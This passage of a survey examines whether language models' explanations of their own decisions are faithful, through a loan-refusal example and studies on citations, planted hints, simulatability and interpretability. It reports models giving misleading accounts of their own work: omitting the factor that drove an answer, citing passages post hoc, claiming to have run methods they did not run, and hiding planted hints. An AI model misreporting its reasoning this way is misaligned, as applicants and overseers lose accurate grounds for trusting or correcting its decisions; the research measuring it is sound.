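GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. GPT-3.5's explanations also almost always left out wealth, but its correlation was still 0.72 because they were right about the other two concepts. The correlation can therefore be high even when explanations have the omission a reader would most want to know about. It is also imprecise when a question has only three concepts. The 90% interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 0.17 to 1.00.

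The hidden influence in this question was partly a safety measure. Both GPT models almost always declined to choose, and their explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. Without the information about wealth, both models frequently chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Many people would want a model to be more careful when a question invites a stereotype, but the explanations are still unfaithful because ambiguity alone didn't produce the refusal.

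On 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 0.50, 0.34 and 0.30 respectively for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude. The models are all old now, and the intervals overlap too much to rank them, but the medical scores are low enough to be worrying. One question was about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but its explanations never cited it as an influence. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, which had much smaller effects (0.07 and 0.10).

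This method changes one concept at a time, which can give wrong results when concepts are correlated. If a researcher deletes a patient's diagnosis but leaves in the drug she takes for it, the model can infer the diagnosis, and the measured effect will be too small. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method mishandles some of these cases. They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions, and it sometimes made mistakes.

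### Correct citations and faithful ones

The same problem arises in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search system finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer, citing a passage for each statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement. A faithful citation must also point to a retrieved passage that causally influenced the statement.

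Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and the search returns a passage that names Berlin. A model could read the answer there and cite the passage. It could also answer from what it learned in training and then look for a passage that agrees, which is called post-rationalization. Both processes produce the same sentence with the same citation, so the output would pass the entailment checks from earlier sections in either case.

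To test whether a model used the passages it cited, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, which is trained to give answers with citations, answer questions using five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. Because a phrase without context supports nothing, they took a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

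When the altered passage was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. A model might cite an altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted the rate at which this happens:

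$$\text{Attributable rate}=P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{not planted})$$

For relevant but uncited passages, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model is set to give the same answer to the same input, so it again doesn't cite the passage.

The control makes a big difference for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Counting a citation to such a passage anywhere in the answer gives a rate of 79 to 90% with planting, which would look very bad without the control. The rate without planting is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that already had a citation. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gives an attributable rate of 11 to 20%.

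Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages in four question sets, the first three based on Wikipedia and the last on other web pages.

| | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
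| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

Training on correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference from the original model was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's citations were less faithful. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves. Still, the result is what one would expect, because the reward did not depend on the citations. A lender that trained a model only to predict defaults would likewise have no reason to expect it to cite the fields that drove its predictions.

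### Why 57% and 15% are not two measurements of the same thing

It is tempting to conclude that the control reduced 57% to 15%, but it can't have done much of that. The 57% comes from relevant but uncited passages, where the control rate is zero as long as the model answers the same input in the same way. The gap must come mostly from other differences between the studies:

- Command R+ has 104 billion parameters and special training in citation, while the Qwen model has about 7 billion and no such specialization.
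- Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, so Wallat and colleagues could plant those words. Qwen doesn't, so Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words of the sentence with the most letters.
- Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, which let the altered passage join the original. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace it.
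- Wallat and colleagues counted only the answers in which the original statement reappeared, 63 to 70% of the total. Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them.

Simple arithmetic can adjust for only the last difference. As a share of all answers, 57% becomes about 36 to 40%, still far above 15%. Nobody has varied the other differences separately. Even within the second study, the rate for a single model ranged from 2.9% to 14.8% depending on the questions, so neither figure describes language models in general. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives 57% as the upper figure for "current attributed RAG systems", although that figure comes from one model under one planting condition.

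### What a moved citation shows

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there and still supported the answer.

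This shows that a few matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that the model's first citation was unfaithful, because the model may well have used the article on the first run. It also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because on the second run the model could have read the article and then cited the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also raise a more charitable reading. The prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the planting put words of the answer in one more passage. Citing that passage could be a clumsy attempt to follow the instruction. This is more plausible for a span that states most of a claim than for a bare "Emperor penguin". Checking a sample of the flagged cases by hand would help, but they haven't done so.

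A citation that stays put also proves little. A model could answer from memory and then match passages by meaning instead of wording, in which case the planted phrase wouldn't change its citation. Changing the cited fact is a more direct test. If a model rejects our applicant and cites "Loan term: 48 months", we can change the term to 12 months and see whether it still rejects them. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes a similar score for documents, the probability of a claim with the cited document present minus its probability with the document removed.

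Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that no test of inputs and outputs can settle whether the cited inputs drove the decision, and researchers need to look inside the model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation rather than ending the sentence.

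The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, here Uganda, appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. A 20% boost to the parts of the model involved in citing produced more than 90% of the missing citations and barely changed the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this small model and with one-fact documents. The experiment tested whether the model cites at all, so it provides less evidence about how a model chooses among several passages.

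That argument is right about the mechanism, but a lender usually needs to know only whether the refusal depended on the cited input. If changing the loan term reverses the refusal, the refusal depended on the loan term, whatever happened inside the model.

### Necessary and sufficient fields

"Depended on" can still mean two things. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a September 2026 study from the bank BNY, test both. A field is necessary if changing it would change the decision, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other information would preserve the decision. For a model $M$ that gave the decision $y$, the scores for a field $f$ are

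$$PN(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_{-f}^{(t)})\neq y\bigr]\qquad\qquad PS(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_{+f}^{(t)})=y\bigr]$$

Here $x_{-f}$ is the input with only $f$ changed, $x_{+f}$ is the input with only $f$ kept, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each score is an average over $n$ valid replies, because a language model may give different answers to the same input.

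Our lender's model always gives the same prediction for the same input, so each score is either 0 or 1. "Changing" a field can mean hiding it from the model, as in the calculation of SHAP values. The predicted risk falls from 0.50 to 0.26 without the loan term, and to 0.36 without the income. Both are below the limit of 0.40, so both fields are necessary. The term is also sufficient, because the risk is 0.46 with only the term known and the lender still refuses. The income isn't sufficient, because the risk is 0.36 with only the income known and the lender approves.

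Suppose a second lender refuses anyone who asks for more than 36 months to repay and anyone who earns less than 2,500 a month. Our applicant breaks both rules. If a field is hidden, the lender treats the rule about that field as met.

| Field | First lender: necessary | First lender: sufficient | Second lender: necessary | Second lender: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term: 48 months | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
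| Income: 2,400 a month | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Savings: unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job: six years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second refusal is overdetermined. The application would still be refused because of the income if the term were changed to 12 months, and because of the term if the income were raised. Neither field therefore gets a higher necessity score than the six years in the job. Testing completeness and soundness by changing one field at a time would wrongly count a letter that gave both real reasons as unsound and a letter that gave no reasons as complete.

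The sufficiency score and SHAP values both identify the right two fields. SHAP averages each field's contribution over every order in which the fields can be added. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, whichever of the two fields is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each averages 0.5. Changing both fields together would also reveal their influence, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A form with 18 fields has 153 pairs and 816 sets of three.

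A letter that cited only the loan term would mislead the applicant in the same way as the explanation in the public housing case, even though the loan term was enough to cause the refusal.

### Eighteen fields and thirteen advisors

Pawar and colleagues applied the two scores to a task in which a language model matches clients with financial advisors. They wrote 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 fields such as age, occupation, financial goals and investible assets. The model was given one profile and descriptions of 13 advisors, chose an advisor, and ranked the three fields that it said had most influenced its choice. The researchers told it to consider whether the outcome would change if a field were different and whether that field alone would determine the outcome, which is roughly what the two scores measure.

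The necessity test replaced one field with the most different valid value, for example by moving an income from the bottom range to the top. The sufficiency test replaced the other 17 fields with a marker for "unknown". Each changed profile was run three times. The eight models tested included GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, so there were only five distinct models, and GPT-5.4 makes up half of every average.

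The first comparison was between the model's order for its three fields and the order of their scores, by rank correlation.

| Model | Agreement with necessity | Agreement with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.45 | 0.45 |
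| GPT-5.4, high | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The stated order therefore contains a little information, but it matters less than whether the model listed the right fields. To check the list, the researchers compared the highest-scoring field the model left out with the lowest-scoring field it cited. The uncited field scored higher on necessity in 57.6% of responses and on sufficiency in 58.1%.

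The explanations were still much better than guesses. If all 18 fields had different scores, three fields picked at random would be the top three only once in 816 attempts, so an uncited field would almost always score higher than one of them. Chance also inflates the 58%. With three runs, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the highest-scoring of 15 uncited fields will sometimes beat the lowest-scoring of three cited ones by luck.

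Averages over several fields are steadier than single-field scores. The three cited fields had a mean necessity score of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. The mean sufficiency scores were 0.264 and 0.261. This comparison favours the uncited fields, since the researchers picked them for their high scores. Even so, three uncited fields usually mattered about as much as the three given to the client as reasons.

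The explanations were a good guide to what usually drives the choice of advisor, but a much weaker one to what drove it for a particular client. Across the 18 fields, how often the models cited a field correlated at 0.90 with its average necessity and at 0.81 with its average sufficiency. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked near the top on both measures. A refusal letter has to explain a particular decision, so a model that cited term and income to everyone might be right about most applicants and still mislead one it had refused for another reason.

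With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose better fields to cite. The share of responses that left out a field with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at the low, medium and high settings. The order of the cited fields didn't improve as steadily.

The scores depend on how the researchers changed each profile. In a separate check with Opus and Haiku, the first-cited field had a necessity score of 0.57 when the new value was very different from the original, but only 0.41 when it was similar. For our applicant, a change from 48 to 47 months would probably make the loan term look irrelevant. A client's net worth, income and investible assets also contain much the same information, so changing only one may have little effect, as with the second lender's two rules. The sufficiency score can instead overstate a field's importance, because a field can score well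 even if the model would have chosen the same advisor with every field unknown.

The researchers ran the same tests on a second task, in which the model rated how risky a prompt was. An uncited feature scored higher than a cited one on necessity in only 25.8% of responses, and on sufficiency in only 8.9%. But each prompt contained just three or four risky features, so a list of three could not leave out many.

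### Stable answers are not necessarily right

Before the main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared prompts that let the model name fields in its own words with a prompt that supplied a fixed list of names. They asked the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the three positions in the explanation changed. In the advisor task, the fixed list reduced the share of positions that changed from 92.9% to 23.5%.

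Much of the improvement comes from consistent wording, since "investible assets" and "money available to invest" count as different answers when the model can choose its own terms. Fixed names are also useful for testing, because researchers know exactly which field to change. But the researchers caution that stability is not evidence of correctness, and their results support this. In the advisor task, the four GPT-5.4 settings largely cited the same fields (an overlap of 0.83 out of 1) and put the shared ones in nearly the same order (0.94), but that order agreed only modestly with the fields' measured influence. A lending model that cited the loan term, income and job in every letter would be perfectly stable, whether or not those fields drove its decisions.

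### Finance and record matching

Smaller models do worse at reporting the direction of an influence. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of finance professionals' licences. Each model was asked whether a field would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, and its reply was compared with the direction in its own SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would give 33%.

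Those figures probably understate what the models could report about a real decision. The question named a field but included no case, so the replies were closer to opinions about finance than to explanations. "Positive" is also ambiguous when the outcome to predict is bankruptcy. But wording doesn't explain every mismatch. In the earlier study of LendingClub loans by AlMarri and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B stated that a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely, but its SHAP values showed that high ratios raised its estimate.

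Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested larger models on record matching, which means deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B decided whether two records matched and scored each field for its influence on the decision. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring fields first and tracked how quickly the models' accuracy fell. If the scores are right, accuracy should drop sharply at the start, leaving a small area under the curve. The models' own scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32, while methods that calculate scores by altering fields and rerunning the model gave areas below 0.1. The test favours those methods because it also alters fields and reruns the model. They also need far more computation.

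Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had arrived at their scores. Claude's explanation was that it had used a rule of thumb, giving positive scores to fields where the two records differed, and had not run a formal method. Llama's explanation changed from one record to the next. ChatGPT-5's replies usually included a claim to have run LIME, with formulas, but several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

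## Predicting a model's behaviour and describing its reasoning

An explanation that omits an input field that affected the model's decision can still help a reader predict its next decision, a quality researchers call simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, someone predicts a model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from counterfactual simulation.

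Suppose a language model refuses our applicant and writes that 48 months is too long a term for someone on 2,400 a month. A predictor, which can be a person or another language model, then guesses what the first model would decide if the applicant asked for 24 months. The explanation makes "approve" the better guess, whereas the predictor would otherwise have only general ideas about lending to go on. Running the first model on the changed form shows whether the guess was right.

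Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score, the normalized simulatability gain:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If a predictor gets 75 of 100 changed applications right without explanations and 82 with them, accuracy rises by 0.07 out of a possible 0.25, so the score is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

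### How much the explanations helped

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of their seven datasets were tables about people, with yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh, Moral Machines, has questions about who should die in an unavoidable road accident. In the six tabular datasets, the changed version of each question used a real record that differed from the original in at most two fields. Five language models acted as predictors.

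Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, for a gain of 28.4%, which is close to the worked example. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

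No model could have reached 100%, because language models sometimes give different answers when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable scores by asking two models every question many times. Gemma 3 27B could have reached 91.0% but scored 34.9%, and Qwen3-32B could have reached 77.8% but scored 35.6%. Randomness accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

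Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5.8 to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to do nothing, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it avoided active measures on principle. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men.

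Mayne and colleagues call such cases "highly misleading", but they count any case where every predictor was wrong when given the explanation. Some of the predictors may have been wrong without it too, in which case the explanation merely failed to correct them.

The mean gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes data and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so a reader would have done better without its explanations. In the income data, changes to race, sex or age didn't make misleading explanations more common. That is more reassuring than the nursing example, though an average over many records can miss an influence that matters in only a few.

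### From better predictions to self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues also conclude that models have information about their own decisions that outsiders can't get. The inference from their results to a description of the model's reasoning has these steps:

1. Predictors who read a model's explanation predict its behaviour better.
2. They do so because the explanation contains information about this particular model, not because any sensible explanation would help.
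3. The model can provide that information because it has privileged access, meaning access to its own internal workings that an outside observer lacks.
4. Therefore the explanation describes at least part of the reasoning behind the decision.

The experiment directly supports the first step, at least for these datasets. One objection to the second is that an explanation may help just by making the predictor more confident in the original answer. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Any firm argument for the original answer, even one with invented reasons, might have reduced these errors somewhat.

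To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table compares the gains for the top three models in each family. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Share of the gain that others provided |
|---|---|---|---|
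| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations improved predictions more than another model's explanations did in every family, and the differences were statistically significant but small. Explanations from a model with no information about the one it was standing in for gave most of the same benefit. Without any explanation, the predictors were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, so an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction per hundred. The second step therefore holds for only a small part of the gain.

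Even that small part may not come from privileged access, because some models write out their reasoning before they answer and could use that text when explaining the answer. Mayne and colleagues reply that the Gemma models don't write out their reasoning first and still had an advantage, as did GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off.

A harder objection is that the same associations may produce both the answer and the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, and Claude a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the researchers switched to a record with more education and a longer stay, the two models gave different answers, and all five predictors got these right only when given each model's own explanation. But GPT-5.2 might emphasise a short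 stay whenever it is asked why people leave jobs, even when explaining a prediction it didn't make. Its explanations could then help predict its answers because its associations are consistent, even if it has no access to its own computation. The experiment can't show whether the explanations depend on such access, because each model explained only its own answers.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, and that privileged access alone doesn't establish this. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be accurate without representing internal states in this way.

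They also found that some earlier tests of introspection didn't require access to the model's internal states. In one, a language model had to predict labels that researchers had computed from those states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better.

The Qwen models' written reasoning predicted their behaviour less well than the summaries they gave users. If explanations predicted behaviour because they described the reasoning, the reasoning itself should have predicted it at least as well. But the reasoning was also 5.4 times as long as the summaries on average, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

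### Which changes to test

A simulatability score depends on which changed inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues criticise methods that change one concept at a time, because they can miss joint effects. They also criticise methods that use a language model to generate the changes, because some of the resulting patient descriptions make no medical sense. Changes that are too large no longer test the explanation. For example, the explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea isn't enough to predict a model's answer when it is asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that answer also depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Using real records that differ in one or two fields avoids most of these problems.

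Similar records also make the task easier. When Mayne and colleagues allowed records to differ in up to three and then up to five fields, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell each time. An applicant who reapplies after a year may have a new job, a higher income and some savings, so the explanation of the first decision would probably be a poorer guide to the second than the main results suggest.

A different choice of inputs removed the gain completely. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations with language models. An automated investigator edited the prompts and resampled the responses to find which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first in the list, and in its reasoning it attributed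 the choice to the show's fame. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave five predictors the conversations, with or without the model's own explanation, and asked whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that the kind of task may explain why their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues, who used structured records and simple classifications.

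Selection probably matters too, because the investigator picked behaviour that seemed unexpected, and common-sense explanations are most likely to fail on such behaviour. A loan form looks much more like the data that Mayne and colleagues used. But applicants are probably more likely to dispute surprising refusals, so a lender shouldn't assume that the average gain applies to disputed cases.

### A useful rule that the model did not compute

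Even an explanation that predicts behaviour perfectly may describe a rule the model never used. Suppose a lender's model refuses applications that closely resemble those for past loans that went unpaid. If most of the unpaid loans were long loans to people on low incomes, "we refuse long loans to people on low incomes" would predict nearly every decision, even though the model only compares applications and contains no such rule.

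Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, may have observed something similar in August. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 sets of 60 labelled points, each described by two numbers, and had it label new points. The labels formed patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. The researchers also asked for the rule behind the predictions and drew the boundary that this rule would produce. They used 20 patterns:

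| Predictions | Stated rule | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Match the data | Matches the data | 6 |
| Largely match the data | Does not match | 4 |
| Do not match | Does not match | 10 |

In four cases, Claude predicted well but gave a plausible rule with the wrong boundary. These rules would have produced different labels from the ones Claude gave, so they can't describe how Claude chose its labels, and they would have misled anyone who used them to predict those labels.

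The six successes are closer to the case of the lender that compares applications. Across all 20 patterns, Claude's predictions agreed 91.0% with a method that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour, and 91.6% with a more elaborate method that also relies on distances. Such a method could reproduce a circle without representing one. If Claude worked this way, "points inside the circle are blue" would predict its labels well but poorly describe how it arrived at them.

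Garnelo and Czarnecki note that they compared behaviour and didn't look inside the model, so the resemblance to a nearest-neighbour method is only suggestive. It also disappears on larger tables. On real datasets, none of 252 standard methods matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions. The results for the ten remaining patterns provide little evidence about self-knowledge, because the researchers compared both the rules and the predictions with the data but didn't systematically compare them with each other.

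This test was also harder than the one Mayne and colleagues set. A model judging a heart patient can draw on medical ideas that people have already put into words, and those ideas may shape both its answer and its explanation. When points are described only by two unnamed coordinates, the model has no such ideas to draw on and has to put a newly found pattern into words itself.

### Looking inside the model

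Researchers can sometimes compare the method described in a model's output with the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for mental addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from components that are easier to interpret, traced how these components influenced one another, and tested their findings by intervening in the original model.

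When Claude added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The interventions make the account of the last digit more credible. Claude used the same component for 6 plus 9 when it completed the year in a journal citation, in effect adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. Replacing this component with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as the account predicts.

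Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe carrying the 1. It learned to add through adjustments that rewarded correct answers, whatever method produced them. The same could easily apply to lending. A model's training text contains many explanations of why banks reject applicants, so it can write a conventional one however it reached its own decision.

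The method a model describes sometimes matches the one it used. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same research, describes a problem that involved the square root of 0.64. Claude said it had computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found that step in its internal computation. For the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

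These are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their work shows that explanations sometimes match the model's computation and sometimes don't, but not how often each happens.

### Training models to report on themselves

If models don't learn from ordinary text to describe themselves accurately, researchers can try to teach them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to do this, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers. In one task, they fed a pattern of internal activity directly into the model and trained it to describe what the pattern represents. For instance, a pattern that appears for Tokyo, New York and Paris might represent city names.

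Another language model rated how closely each description matched a reference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.1 out of 100 without training and 76.2 with it. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama patterns, scored 70.3, and a version of Llama nearly nine times as large scored at most 74.1. A model therefore seems to have some advantage in describing itself, but the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on Llama-3.1-8B's patterns. The advantage may come more from similar internal representations, which make the patterns easier to read, than from being the same model.

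Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether removing part of an input, such as a hint, would change the answer, and again found an advantage for self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues didn't find this advantage with their more varied prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. For each model, the other predicted these effects as well as the model itself did. The researchers are unsure why the results differ, since both studies compared these two models. Privileged access may be fragile, or it may take more training data to appear across such varied tasks.

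Training a model to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

A model's report about itself can also be correct for the wrong reason. In October, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reported that ordinary training on simple internal signals leads to "causal bypass", in which the report isn't based on the signal it is supposed to describe. Changing the signals during training fixed this, presumably because the model could then be right only by tracking them. The experiment used low-level signals, which are very different from the reasons for refusing a loan. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. It cites a study in which models were no better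 at estimating their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, than at estimating that of other models.

### Three standards for one explanation

The word "faithful" can hide which of several standards an explanation has met. They come apart even for a single sentence, such as "48 months is too long a term for someone on 2,400 a month":

| Standard | Question for this sentence | What the evidence supports |
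|---|---|---|
| Matching the input | Does the form give these values? | Strong models usually copy values from short forms correctly |
| Predicting behaviour | Would the model approve 24 months, or a higher income? | Partly met on structured records, and not met in the tests on unexpected behaviour |
| Describing the internal process | Did the model weigh the term against the income, or do something else? | Met in a few traced cases and not in others; no general evidence for decisions like this one |

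An explanation can meet one standard without meeting another. "I carried the 1" misdescribes how Claude adds, but anyone who follows that method will predict every sum Claude gets right. A letter could misquote our applicant's income as 2,000 and still help them guess correctly how the model would treat a shorter loan. A true account of the internal process might consist of thousands of small influences, too many for any applicant to use for prediction.

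## Making the decision depend on the fields that are named

When a letter omits something that drove a refusal, the lender can either decide again without that factor, so that the letter becomes true, or keep the decision and add the factor to the letter. The lender should decide again if the omitted factor was the applicant's religion, but should correct the letter if it was the 48-month term.

### The planted-hint test

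Researchers often judge such methods by planting an item that the explanation might leave out. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the answer switches to the hinted option, the hint probably made the difference, and a complete explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known version of this test, which Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025. It uses six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and information obtained unethically. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

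A lender could run the same test by adding the line "Note from the branch: probably not one for us" to an application. If the model approves the loan without the note but refuses it with the note, a refusal letter that cites only the 48-month term leaves out the deciding factor.

Young ran the test on 12 openly available models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and an applicant would normally see only the final answer. The results also depended on how the cases were classified, with three methods giving overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

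Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test treats any omission as unfaithfulness, although a short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model. In some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned the hint more often when allowed more computation at answer time, up to 90% of the time in some settings. The objection is fair for a model's reasoning as a whole but weaker for a refusal letter, because even a short letter has to mention a note that turned an approval into a refusal.

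Another gap in the test is more worrying for letters. The test measures whether explanations are complete but not whether they are sound, because it includes only cases where the hint mattered. A model that mentioned every hint it saw, including those with no effect, would score 100%.

### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

The removal method by Luo and colleagues changes the decision to fit the explanation. It uses a second language model as an assistant and has four steps:

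1. The assistant lists the concepts in the input.
2. The main model gives its decision and an explanation, and the assistant marks which concepts the explanation credits.
3. The assistant deletes the uncredited concepts from the input and leaves the rest as it was.
4. The main model decides again in a new conversation, where it can't see the original input or its first reply. The user receives only this second decision and explanation.

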